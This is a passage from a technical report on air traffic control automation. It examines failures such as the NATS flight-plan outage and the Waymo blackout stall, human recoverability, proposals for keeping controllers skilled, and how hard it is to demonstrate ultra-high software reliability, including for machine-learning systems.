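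The remaining fallback was for staff to enter plans by hand while NATS limited flights to the number they could manage. There was much more time to respond than in the two accidents. According to figures widely reported afterwards, the centre had about four hours of plans already stored when automatic processing stopped, so controllers could carry on normally at first.

Restoring the system took longer than that. According to Newswav's *Engineer's password problem contributed to air traffic control failure* (2024), a junior engineer on site began checks immediately, but more than half an hour passed before anyone contacted a more senior colleague. That colleague was working remotely, and the system could not readily verify their login. Massy-Beresford reports in *UK ATC Failure Report Highlights Lack Of Planning For Major Incidents* that it took 90 minutes for the person who could restart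 the system to reach the site.

Manual entry was far too slow to replace the computer. Fifteen million plans over five years is an average of about 340 an hour, including nights and the quiet months of the pandemic. Manual entry that day is usually put at about 60 an hour, less than a fifth of that average, and this was one of the busiest days of the year. Airlines cancelled or delayed hundreds of flights, and the disruption reportedly affected more than 700,000 passengers.

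No aircraft came to harm. NATS (2023) stated that safety was maintained throughout, which is credible because controllers still had their radar, their radios and the traffic they were already separating. They lost information about flights that mostly had not taken off yet, and those flights could wait safely on the ground. If the same failure had hit software that was actively separating aircraft, nobody would have had four hours to respond.

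NATS has since put in a fix, and the independent panel made 34 recommendations. The fix deals with the input that caused this failure, but it doesn't guarantee that the main system and its backup will respond differently to the next plan that neither can process.

### Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025

Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat traffic lights that have lost power as four-way stops, but a car sometimes requests a check from a person at a remote centre to confirm that it has interpreted the situation correctly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company set up these checks out of caution when its fleet was small.

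On 20 December a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Up to 130,000 customers lost electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so the driving software could handle them. But so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that staff could not keep up, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

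Waymo gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times, but an invented example shows how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose ten helpers can each handle one request a minute, and the fleet normally sends two a minute. The helpers are idle most of the time, and every car gets a prompt answer. If a power cut raises the rate to 15 a minute, the queue grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and the next will wait 15 minutes, even though each helper works as fast and accurately as before.

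The loss of mobile networks may have been a second cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked them out too, which would have made it harder for cars to reach the helpers. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. If both happened, the power cut left cars needing help and also disrupted the networks they used to request it.

A driverless car's usual fallback is a safe stop, and a stopped car is not under the same time pressure as two converging aircraft. But the stop is safe mainly for the people in the car. A car stopped in a junction can delay a fire engine, and dozens of them can block a district. An analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some of the stranded taxis were blocking other taxis. Clearing them could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote service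 handles each car separately.

Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Like NATS, it reduced demand when people couldn't keep up.

Waymo also announced changes within days. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, and Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the update was being rolled out across the fleet. The company also promised better emergency procedures, closer coordination with the city and updated training for the emergency services. If the cars send fewer requests, the queues should be shorter, but the requests were there to check the software's judgement, so the update relies more on the car being right.

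It is also tailored to power cuts. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported renewed calls for stricter regulation, including from Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University. Koopman argued that after the problems during a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake is a harder test because it could damage roads, signals and communications together, and the helpers might be in the affected area.

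### Failed takeovers and failed backups

| Event | What the automation did | How it failed | Fallback | Time available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Flew the aircraft and prevented stalls | Disconnected when speed readings disagreed | Two copilots and a procedure | 46 seconds to the lasting stall warning | 228 deaths |
| Überlingen | Labelled radar tracks and warned of conflicts | Maintenance work removed several functions | One controller, then TCAS | 3 min 38 s for a routine instruction | 71 deaths |
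| UK flight plans | Converted flight plans for controllers' systems | One plan stopped both main system and backup | Manual entry and less traffic | About 4 hours of stored plans | Mass disruption, no accident |
| Waymo | Drove taxis and asked for confirmation | Sent more requests than staff could answer | Remote helpers, then a pause in service | No fixed deadline for a stopped car | Blocked streets |

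Air France 447 is the clearest case of humans failing to take over from automation. The pilots had a flyable aircraft and a procedure that would have worked, but they lost control before they understood the problem. The design made their job harder because the stall warning encouraged the wrong action and the cockpit displays listed the consequences of the failure without identifying its cause. Calling the accident pilot error would leave those design faults uncorrected.

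The UK failure came from the design of the backup computer, which protected only against a broken machine. More training for controllers would not have helped the backup read the plan. Multiplying the failure rates of a system and its backup gives an unreliable estimate of the chance that both fail when they can fail from the same cause, as they did here. The human part of the fallback worked well once NATS had cut the traffic, although its engineers were slow to restart the computer.

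In San Francisco the helpers may have answered every request correctly, but the fallback was too small for an event that affected many cars at once. Companies can staff such a service cheaply if cars need help at different times, but in a city-wide power cut many need it at the same time. Europe's planned Level 4 automation could have the same weakness. If a line of thunderstorms pushes several sectors outside the limits of their automation, they will all need a person within a short time. A centre with one safeguarder for several sectors would then need a way to decide which sector gets help first and a way to keep the others safe while they wait.

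Überlingen doesn't fit either group well. The controller had been doing the job all along, so he never took over from automation. He made mistakes, but he was working without the alert, the telephone and the colleague meant to catch such mistakes. Each was unavailable for a reason that seemed acceptable by itself, and nobody was responsible for checking what remained. Then TCAS, which still worked, gave an instruction that conflicted with the controller's, and another fallback is of little use if people don't know which one to obey.

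The outcomes also match the time available more closely than how good the people were. NATS' engineers had a poor few hours, with a late call for help, a login problem and a long drive, but nobody died. The Air France copilots had less than a minute to get one thing right, and their aircraft crashed.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

All four events became well known because something went wrong. A crew that loses its airspeed readings for a minute, holds the aircraft level and lands on time doesn't become the subject of a 200-page report. These cases therefore help show how fallbacks fail, but they reveal almost nothing about how often they do.

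Air France 447 is unusual because the investigators looked for crews that had recovered from similar failures. Besides the 13 cases with flight data, BEA compared reports and statements from 17 similar events, two of which were also among the 13. That makes 28 different events in which the crews recovered, compared with one, Air France 447, in which the crew did not. The failure rate can't be taken as one in 29, because BEA left out several other known events for lack of information, and there were probably more that nobody reported in enough detail to recognise. Each extra success would lower the rate. But some of the successful crews were plainly surprised and confused, and might have failed in slightly different conditions.

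To show that automation caused the failures, researchers would need to compare crews or controllers who had used different amounts of automation and then faced the same problem. Even a full count of accidents and recoveries would not be enough. The Air France pilots were startled, lacked relevant training, and were flying at night in turbulence with confusing displays. BEA listed several possible reasons for the long nose-up input but could not say which was decisive.

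None of these cases involves software that was separating aircraft when it failed. The closest is Überlingen, where a human controller was separating aircraft with tools that are now more than twenty years old. During the flight-plan failure, British controllers were still separating traffic themselves, so their success doesn't show whether a controller could take over after years of monitoring an automated system without having to intervene.

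Recording ordinary recoveries as carefully as accidents would provide better evidence. An air traffic centre could log each time its automation handed back a task or a controller overrode it, along with how long the controller took and how much separation remained between the aircraft. Incident reports alone won't provide this data, because people tend to report what alarmed them. BEA found that analysts learned the safety lessons of some incidents only when they later studied the recorded flight data, sometimes without testimony from the crew about what they had seen or thought.

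## Ways to keep controllers able to take over

Centres would need years to build up such records, but planners have to decide before then how far to automate. The cautious answer is to automate only as far as people can still recover from a failure. Its supporters usually also want measures that keep controllers in practice and aware of the traffic. Some of these measures could also help in centres that automate further.

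### Stopping at a suggestion

The National Research Council panel recommended a high level of automation for tasks with little uncertainty or risk. An example would be telling the next centre when a flight will arrive, which controllers once did by voice. For tasks with more uncertainty and risk, which would include keeping aircraft apart, the panel said the computer should at most suggest a preferred option.

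The panel also advised that controllers carry out the suggestion themselves, by voice or by hand, because this encourages them to review it first. The Master Plan departs from this advice at Level 2, its target for 2035, where the computer carries out a solution once the controller accepts it. Levels 3 and 4 exceed the limit on decisions as well.

The panel allowed for exceptions in which designers could automate risky decisions further, if their design kept controllers vigilant, skilled, aware of the traffic and working as a team, and if people could still recover from a failure. Designers would have to prove that they meet these conditions, which is hard while nobody knows how long controllers need to recover from a complete failure in dense traffic.

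Another of the panel's rules is that recovery should not depend on skills that are likely to fade. This is compatible with its advice to preserve manual skills through recurrent training if a failure only requires people to perform tasks they still do every day or regularly rehearse. A controller who has spent years approving the automation's solutions shouldn't have to solve thirty conflicts by hand, but might manage to send aircraft into prearranged holding patterns after practising it often enough.

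*Collaboration with Automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024) predicts that in the near future regulators will approve only automation that leaves people in control, mainly because AI isn't yet dependable enough for safety-critical work. It cites a vision system for spotting debris on runways, which found 1,566 objects and missed 215, about one in eight. Unreliability is a weaker reason for a lasting limit than the panel's, because developers can improve a detector, and this one dates from 2023. But better software doesn't improve a controller's ability to take over, and probably reduces it by leaving the controller with less to do.

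### What controllers and pilots ask for

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) takes the strictest position. *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) restates IFATCA's policy that AI should only support controllers' decisions, not replace them. A controller who is responsible for decisions should always be able to manage their area safely if the tools fail. Taken literally, this would limit traffic to what a controller can handle without the tools, however good the tools are.

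IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024) objects to the "left-over" strategy, in which designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. As Bainbridge had warned, this leaves operators to handle the hardest situations when they have become too passive to contribute much. IFATCA wants technology that strengthens what controllers do instead of replacing it. It also suggests abandoning scales of automation, because they treat person and machine as separate and make removing the person look like the goal.

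In *Automation in the field of Air Traffic Management* (2015), Airbus, ATCEUC (a European group of controllers' unions), ECA (the European pilots' association) and IFATCA jointly called for the human decision to take priority over the system at every level of automation, especially during recovery from a failure. They also wanted more automation, including better conflict detection and fewer routine chores such as radio frequency changes. Three of the four have an interest in the outcome because they represent people whose jobs automation could change or remove. Airbus, which sells highly automated aircraft, does not share that interest.

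Pilots' organisations have a narrower demand: people must be able to override an AI system at all times (African Pilot, 2026). Level 4 of the Master Plan could satisfy it, since the safeguarder can intervene, but this ability is not much use if the safeguarder can't tell which of 45 aircraft needs help.

Fear of blame could also discourage unsure controllers from overriding the automation. IFATCA's policy is that controllers should not be liable if an automated system's advice leads to a loss of separation. But the federation expects that controllers who reject the advice and then have a loss of separation would in practice be held responsible.

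The associations and the planners also disagree about what a controller needs to know. The Master Plan would tie controllers' competence to the system they operate rather than to particular sectors, while IFATCA (2025) opposes licences based solely on the automation. It argues that controllers learn part of the job only through experience and can't easily explain it to others. That knowledge would matter most when the software has stopped and the controller has to judge which way traffic usually turns around a storm.

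### Sharing traffic flight by flight

Most plans raise the level of automation for all flights together. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) studies an alternative in which the machine fully controls some flights while a controller handles the others in the same airspace. The controller still does the whole job, but for fewer aircraft, and each flight has one clear decision-maker.

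The centre in Maastricht, which controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, is developing this approach. It plans to give simple, routine flights to the machine and leave complex ones to controllers. In an early simulator test of the idea, De Rooij let Maastricht's controllers decide which flights to delegate. They mostly ignored the computer's suggestions. Most also rejected a simple geographic split, with the machine running one sector and the controller another, and preferred to divide traffic by how flights interact with one another.

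The preference makes sense because such a division can split many pairs of aircraft between the controller and the machine. Suppose a controller keeps 15 of 45 aircraft and the machine takes the other 30. Of the 990 pairs, 105 belong entirely to the controller and 435 to the machine. The remaining 450 are mixed, with one aircraft from each side. If the aircraft in a mixed pair are on course to meet, the controller and the machine might each wait for the other to act, or both might turn their aircraft in incompatible ways. If the same side handles aircraft that are likely to interact, fewer conflicts are mixed.

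To divide traffic this way, the software has to estimate how complex each flight is. De Rooij added single flights to snapshots of real traffic and asked controllers to rate them. Their ratings differed, but they reliably identified the simplest and the most complex flights, so a centre may not need to adjust the division for each controller.

In the last and most realistic experiment, controllers preferred a division based on interactions to a simpler one based on traffic flows. The interaction-based division was also slightly more efficient. De Rooij also concluded that the machine should be able to give the same instructions as a controller and follow the same agreements with neighbouring centres. Otherwise the controller and the machine work to different rules in the same airspace.

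These results are encouraging about how to divide the work, but they don't show that a controller could take over the machine's share after a failure. The controller in the example would have three times as many aircraft, two-thirds of them unfamiliar. The unfamiliar flights should be the easier ones, and the controller would have practised on the harder ones every day. But a storm that closes a route can make simple flights complex, and this could happen to many flights at once.

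### Automation that gives work back

Varying the level of automation during a shift can also keep controllers practised. Adaptable automation lets the controller choose the level, while adaptive automation changes it automatically, for example when the system estimates that the controller has too much or too little to do. The National Research Council recommended considering adaptable automation wherever designers automate decisions heavily, because it can regulate workload, reduce complacency and maintain manual skills.

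In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues propose a closer partnership in which the division of work between controller and AI changes continuously. The AI does the routine, high-volume work, and control can pass quickly to the controller in an emergency. They present this as design principles and do not test whether controllers recover better. People find rapid takeovers in an emergency the hardest, and Pham and colleagues accept that any method of transferring control has to allow for the time people need to regain awareness.

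Returning work to controllers before anything goes wrong would probably be more useful. A system could give the controller one stream of arrivals for twenty minutes each hour and then take it back. The work would have to resemble what the controller would do after a failure, because supervisors in Badea's experiment who were given an extra task to keep them engaged did no better after the automation failed.

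If the system returns work when the controller has little to do, the controller practises mainly in light traffic, but the dangerous failure happens in heavy traffic. If controllers choose when to switch the automation off, some may rarely do so. Every change also creates a chance to lose track of which tasks the controller is handling and which the system is handling. Pilots already have this problem. The National Research Council warned that the software managing an aircraft's flight path had sometimes left them confused about which mode it was in.

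### Displays that show what the machine intends

A controller can take over faster if they know what the automation was about to do. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, starts from the idea that people and automation can manage the same traffic at different levels, with one working with goals and the other with detailed plans. When the automation becomes less able to work alone, it consults the controller. It should present the problem at the controller's level, so they don't have to reconstruct it from raw data.

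For example, a controller might know that all flights should pass south of a storm but not which turn the software planned for each. If the software could no longer fit two of them through the gap, a useful display would show those two flights, their planned turns and the point where the plans stopped working. The controller could then decide to delay one of the two without first examining every other flight.

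Pham and colleagues distinguish information needed immediately from explanations that people can study later. During an emergency, a controller needs to see what the system is doing. With more time, the controller can learn to predict the system's behaviour by examining why it recommended a diversion, including what weather data it used and how it weighed them. De Rooij adds that controllers might accept software more readily if it solved conflicts the way they do. This could also help with recovery, since a controller would inherit traffic arranged in a familiar way.

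Both display proposals still need tests that measure recovery times. They seem best suited to failures that the software can detect. If it has swapped two aircraft's callsigns, the display will show clear and sensible planned actions for the wrong aircraft. A controller may then trust the mistaken instruction more than if it had come without an explanation.

### Regular manual practice

IFATCA's policy calls for a refresher course on current procedures and equipment at least once a year. IFATCA's *Review of Automation Policies* (2024) proposed that controllers also train in automation failures and fallback procedures at least yearly, and suggested that they would be confident in handling failures if they trained more often.

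Controllers can feel confident without being skilled, and a yearly course gives them very little practice. Two eight-hour days would be about 1% of the 1,500 hours a controller might spend supervising in a year. That may be enough for controllers to remember a procedure, such as whom to call and how to stop new traffic, but it seems much less likely to preserve their ability to picture a crowded sector and solve conflicts quickly.

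Simulators can safely provide more hours of practice, but the U.S. Air Force allows them to supply at most half of the time its controllers need to stay proficient. Under such a rule, controllers at a centre with automated separation would regularly have to separate real traffic by hand.

Live practice adds risk if people make more mistakes than the software does. Suppose the automation in a sector fails once every five years, and practice cuts the chance of a loss of separation after a failure from 7% to 1%, the figures from the earlier head-on example. Practice would then prevent 0.06 losses of separation every five years. Controllers who worked the sector by hand 5% of the time would spend about 2,190 hours doing so over those five years. Practice would therefore reduce the total number of losses of separation only if manual control caused less than one extra loss per 36,500 hours.

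A failure in heavy traffic would endanger several pairs of aircraft at once, making practice more valuable. But if the automation failed only once in fifty years, the benefit would be a tenth as large for the same amount of practice. The case for live practice therefore weakens as the automation becomes more reliable, even though controllers then have less experience of failures. Simulator practice doesn't have this drawback, so it makes sense to do most of the difficult practice there and keep live sessions for lighter traffic.

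IFATCA accepts that some skills may stop mattering, as happened when radar arrived, but says it is hard to identify which ones. An old skill is still necessary if a fallback procedure depends on it. Even with radar, controllers at Seattle in 1999 had to fall back on paper strips when their displays went dark.

### Limits on traffic

Limiting traffic lets controllers recover from a system failure even if they have lost some skill. IFATCA's 2024 review recommended basing the amount of traffic controllers handle partly on their proficiency with a new system until they have enough experience. In 2025 the federation added that if a company doesn't provide the training to maintain skills, it should reduce the volume and complexity of traffic to match controllers' lower skill when the system fails.

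That last proposal has a weakness, because reducing traffic after the automation fails is too late for the aircraft already in the sector. The cap has to apply while the automation is still working.

A moderate cap on traffic could make up for a substantial loss of skill. In the earlier example, doubling the time a controller needed for each conflict lowered the limit by only 30%, from about 40 aircraft to 28, because the number of conflicts falls faster than the number of aircraft.

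A centre would need to base its cap on simulator tests in which the automation fails without warning, using the slower results rather than the median.

Planners can also limit complexity without reducing the number of flights. The National Research Council preferred a future with more direct routes that still kept some consistency, partly because this would help controllers picture the traffic and recover from failures. Airlines would give up some of the fuel savings from completely free routing.

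### The case for automating further

Capacity is the main argument against all these limits. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects European traffic to grow by around 5% a year until 2030, which would add about a third in six years. If each controller handles no more traffic than before, centres need more controllers, and they already have too few. *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, from the German aerospace centre DLR, presents a virtual partner meant to let one controller work without a human colleague. This would ease the shortage, but it would also remove the second person who could notice a mistake or take half the traffic after a failure, help that the controller at Überlingen badly needed.

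European research policy has tried to promote automation while preparing for its failures. One SESAR call on CORDIS, the EU's research database, is for ambitious designs in which people supervise or intervene instead of operating the system directly. According to another call on CORDIS, greater dependence on automation makes it important to plan for failures and maintain a skilled workforce.

Supporters of the limits reply that automation can add capacity without taking over risky decisions. Airbus and the three associations thought linking the tools already used in different centres could raise capacity significantly. This is plausible, but a controller who has to consider every solution can consider only a limited number per hour. Beyond that point, more capacity requires either more controllers or fewer human decisions.

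Human error is another reason to automate further, but Homola's simulations give this argument only partial support. Participants working with the algorithm had about half as many losses of separation as the algorithm alone at double traffic, but slightly more at triple traffic. Keeping a person involved in decisions may therefore improve safety at moderate traffic densities and reduce it at very high ones, at least with software like Homola's.

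IFATCA replies in its guidance that "it's all human failure", because people also design and build the technology. It therefore sees no meaningful choice between human and technical failure, and says the question is how to divide responsibility. This is a fair warning against blaming whoever was on duty, but it doesn't show which arrangement causes fewer accidents. A design error could affect every sector at once, while a tired controller usually affects one. However, engineers can test a design for years before anyone relies on it.

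A supervisor who can't keep up makes a system look safer than it is, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Gaube and colleagues warned about this illusion of human control, and IFATCA largely agrees. Its policy is that controllers should bear less responsibility as automation increases and their ability to intervene declines. It also calls for a risk assessment of whether controllers could intervene after a disruption, given the traffic, complexity and backup systems.

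A safety case should rely on controllers to recover from automation failures only as far as tests show they can. If a centre's controllers responded too slowly to unannounced failures in a simulator, the centre would have to reduce its traffic or stop relying on them to recover, in which case the automation would have to be dependable enough without them.

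## How reliable a system must be when people cannot rescue it

If a centre stops counting on its controllers to recover, its software has to fail less often to keep the traffic equally safe. A short formula shows how much less often:

**accident rate = f × (1 − r) × c**

Here *f* is the rate of hazardous failures per hour, and *r* is recoverability, the chance that people complete a recovery in the time available. *c* is the chance that a failure ends in an accident if nobody recovers from it. A failure is hazardous if aircraft would lose separation unless somebody stepped in, so an outage in an empty sector doesn't count.

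Suppose the target is at most one accident in a billion hours of operating a sector, and *c* is 0.1. If controllers recover from 99 hazardous failures in 100, one in a thousand ends in an accident, and the software can have at most one hazardous failure per million hours. If they never recover, one in ten ends in an accident, and the limit is one hazardous failure per hundred million hours.

A small drop in people's ability to recover from failures matters most when they almost always recover. In the earlier head-on example, recovery fell from 99% to 93%, so the software would have to fail one-seventh as often to keep the accident rate the same. If people recover from only one failure in ten, losing that ability entirely raises the accident rate by just 11%.

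The failure rate and the recovery rate also affect each other. An upgrade that makes failures ten times rarer gives controllers a tenth as much experience handling them. If they then recovered from 90% of failures instead of 99%, the accident rate would be the same as before the upgrade.

The value of *c* is also debatable. Many aircraft that lose separation miss each other by luck, and TCAS keeps others apart. But TCAS doesn't count towards separation under ICAO's concept, so a strict analyst could count only the misses due to luck. If that put *c* at 0.5, software without human rescue could be allowed to fail at most once in 500 million hours.

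### Where aviation targets come from

The one-in-a-billion figure resembles a real requirement for airliners, that a catastrophic failure condition must occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say this is probably the most frequently quoted requirement of its kind.

Regulators derived the limit for each catastrophic failure from accident records. Serious accidents were happening about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited accidents from all system failures combined to one in ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and allowed each one a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion flight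 hours.

The result is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini note that a failure at this rate has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Air traffic services have used a single limit that covers every cause, including controllers' mistakes, whereas the aircraft figure applies to each catastrophic failure separately. EUROCONTROL's safety requirement ESARR 4, which EU rules have since replaced, allowed air traffic management to contribute directly to at most 1.55 accidents in a hundred million flight hours. That is about 15 times the aircraft figure for one failure, but only about a sixth of the combined figure for a hundred failures.

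To apply such a budget to separation software, a designer has to convert it from flight hours to sector hours and decide what share the software gets. A sector with 15 aircraft accumulates 15 flight hours every hour, so the European figure equals about 230 accidents per billion sector hours. A hundredth of that would limit the software to 2.3, close to the illustrative target, and a tenth would limit it to 23. Designers can't determine the right share from accident records.

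Buyers of ground equipment have also specified availability, the proportion of time that a system works. The FAA's Advanced Automation System, an earlier modernisation programme, required one key computer system to be unavailable for no more than 3 seconds a year. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this measure can mislead, because a few long outages are probably less dangerous than many short ones, or than certain kinds of wrong output. For example, a computer that swapped two callsigns would still count as available.

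The aircraft requirement has a large exception for software faults. The certification guidance of the time stated that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, and directed developers to follow good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini summarized the result: regulators demand a very low failure probability and, since nobody can prove that a system meets it, adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification".

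### How long a test would have to run

If software fails at a constant rate *f*, the chance that it runs for *N* hours without failing is e^(−*fN*). That chance drops to 5% when *fN* is about 3. After *N* hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*N*. The table applies this to the illustrative target, with *c* at 0.1.

| Chance that people recover | Software may fail once in | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one sector | Time for 1,000 sectors |
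|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 93% | 7 million hours | 21 million | 2,400 years | 2.4 years |
| 50% | 50 million hours | 150 million | 17,000 years | 17 years |
| 0% | 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

A large trial could plausibly supply the evidence for the first row, but for the last row the trial would run longer than the software stayed in use. A looser target would shorten the trial considerably. With a tenth of the European budget, software without human rescue would need about 13 million failure-free hours, or 18 months in a thousand sectors.

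Even these figures hold only if all thousand sectors run identical software that nobody changes, and if their hours count as separate evidence, which is doubtful when fifty of them are under the same storm. A single failure would raise the requirement in the last row from 300 million hours to about 474 million. If engineers then fixed the fault, they would have a new program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that only another long run without failures can show that the fix hasn't done so.

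An observer with no prior opinion of the software, who has seen it run for some period without failing, should give even odds that it will run for the same period again without failing. Ten years without a failure in one sector would justify even odds on the next ten. Anyone who wants much more confidence needs grounds for it beyond that record.

Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies being tested at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

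Removing bugs improves software less and less, because testers first find the faults that show up most often. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs from an earlier experiment and extrapolated each program's rate of improvement until it met their requirement. Finding the last bug alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. That is about 44 million hours, so a single such fault, if hazardous, would break the limit of one failure in a hundred million hours.

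### Backups that fail together

Engineers normally compensate for an unreliable component by adding a backup. Suppose separation software fails once in 10,000 hours and its backup fails to take over once in 10,000 attempts. Multiplying the two gives one failure in 100 million hours, which is the reliability required when people cannot rescue the system. A modest trial could check each part.

The multiplication is valid only if the main system and the backup fail independently. If 1% of the main system's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, those failures alone occur once in a million hours, a hundred times the limit. The limit can be met only if fewer than one in 10,000 of the main system's failures have a shared cause. In the British flight-plan system, that share was very high because the backup was identical to the main system.

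Having a separate team write the backup should help, but the backup may still fail on the same inputs as the main system. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 separately written versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

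Part of the reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose one input in a thousand is hard, and each of two versions fails on half the hard inputs and none of the others. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one input in 4 million. But if their failures are independent only among the hard inputs, both fail on a quarter of those, or one input in 4,000. The backup therefore halves the failures instead of cutting them by a factor of 2,000.

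Testing can't easily show that versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. Engineers could test them for a hundred years, most likely see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Measuring the rate of joint failures would take as long as testing a single program of the same reliability.

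Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that separately designed versions of software still give some gain in reliability over a single version, but no agreement on the size of that gain.

A more promising arrangement, which Littlewood worked out with John Rushby, pairs a complex main system with a backup simple enough that it may have no faults. The pair fails only if the main system fails and the backup has a fault. Whether the backup has a fault doesn't depend on which input arrives, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. If the main system fails once in 100,000 hours and an assessor is 99.9% sure that the backup has no faults, the pair meets the hundred-million-hour figure. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the calculation as pure arithmetic that any engineer can do easily.

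Checking the main system's share could take less than two weeks across a thousand sectors. Justifying 99.9% is much harder, and the assessor may still doubt both parts for the same reason, such as a possible mistake in the requirements that both teams used. The approach also needs a task that simple software can do, so independent systems that only check whether aircraft are about to come too close are much better candidates than a second program that plans all the traffic.

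### Simulation, shadow operation and proof

Computers can now simulate the hours of testing that real operation can't provide. Ten thousand simulated sectors running at a hundred times normal speed would complete 300 million hours in under two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has changed the problem in this way. But the simulator may be wrong, and so may the program that judges whether each answer was right. The fault in the British system, for example, involved two places with the same name, so a simulator that gave every place a unique name would never have exposed it, even in 300 million hours.

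In shadow operation, the software receives live data instead of invented traffic and makes its own decisions, but controllers continue to separate the aircraft. Engineers compare the software's decisions with the controllers'. This puts nobody at risk and includes the odd events of real operation. However, the aircraft follow the controllers' instructions, so the software never has to deal with the consequences of its own. It is also tested only on traffic that controllers can handle, while planners want to use it for traffic that they can't. Shadow operation could detect many faults early, and if run in enough sectors it could support a claim of one failure in a million hours. Supporting the claim in the last row of the table would still take the same 34 years.

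Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of testing a sample of cases. Engineers could prove that a program never issues an instruction that brings two aircraft within 5 miles of each other, provided that the reported positions are accurate and the wind stays within stated limits. The proof would cover every possible arrangement of traffic, including those that no test would reach, but it would guarantee nothing when the positions are wrong. Littlewood and Strigini considered this gap between the mathematical description and the real world a more fundamental weakness than mistakes in the proof itself, which better tools can reduce. By 2011, they found that the tools had improved but nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

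The development process is the weakest of these sources on its own. Suppose a company has used one method on ten products, and all ten achieved the required reliability. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor with no other information should give the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of doing the same, which leaves about an 8% chance that it falls short. Few companies could show that their first ten products had succeeded.

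These kinds of evidence are stronger together than any one of them is alone. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea of a fixed limit, which other writers had wrongly attributed to them. How much reliability anyone can justifiably claim depends on the system and the evidence. They give nuclear protection software, which can in principle consist of a few lines of code, as one extreme and the huge interconnected systems of air traffic control as the other.

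### What machine learning adds

Programmers write conventional software to meet stated requirements, and a reviewer can trace each line back to one. A machine-learning model instead gets its behaviour from examples. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains how this undermines the standard check of test coverage. Testers measure how much of the code their tests have run, because code that has not been run could hide a fault. In a neural network, nearly every part is used in every calculation, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

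Testing on data that the model hasn't seen works better, but the 3/*N* rule still applies. If a model makes no errors on a million independent test cases, its error rate could still be 3 in a million. At one decision a minute, that is an error about every 5,600 hours. Many of these errors would be harmless, but to keep hazardous failures to one in a hundred million hours, no more than about one error in 18,000 could be hazardous.

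The test cases also have to resemble the conditions in which the model will be used. The training data for a model built on ten years of European traffic may not include a volcanic ash cloud that closes half the continent's airspace. The model will still produce an answer in that situation, and the answer may look like any other. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, work through a hypothetical case in which AI recommends a landing sequence after an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land. They trace one possible failure to data at the edge of the conditions the system was built for. A warning at that edge would help, but they note that the edge could be difficult to detect and that validating such limits is an open research problem.

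Silent errors of this kind reduce recoverability as well as reliability. Suppose nine failures in ten are obvious and controllers recover from 99% of them, while one in ten is silent and controllers recover from only half of those. Average recoverability is then 94%, and silent failures account for 85% of the failures that controllers don't recover from. To keep the accident rate the same as if controllers recovered from 99% of all failures, the software could fail only once in about 6 million hours instead of once in a million. Making obvious failures rarer would barely change the accident rate.

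### Learning assurance and the 2025 rule proposal

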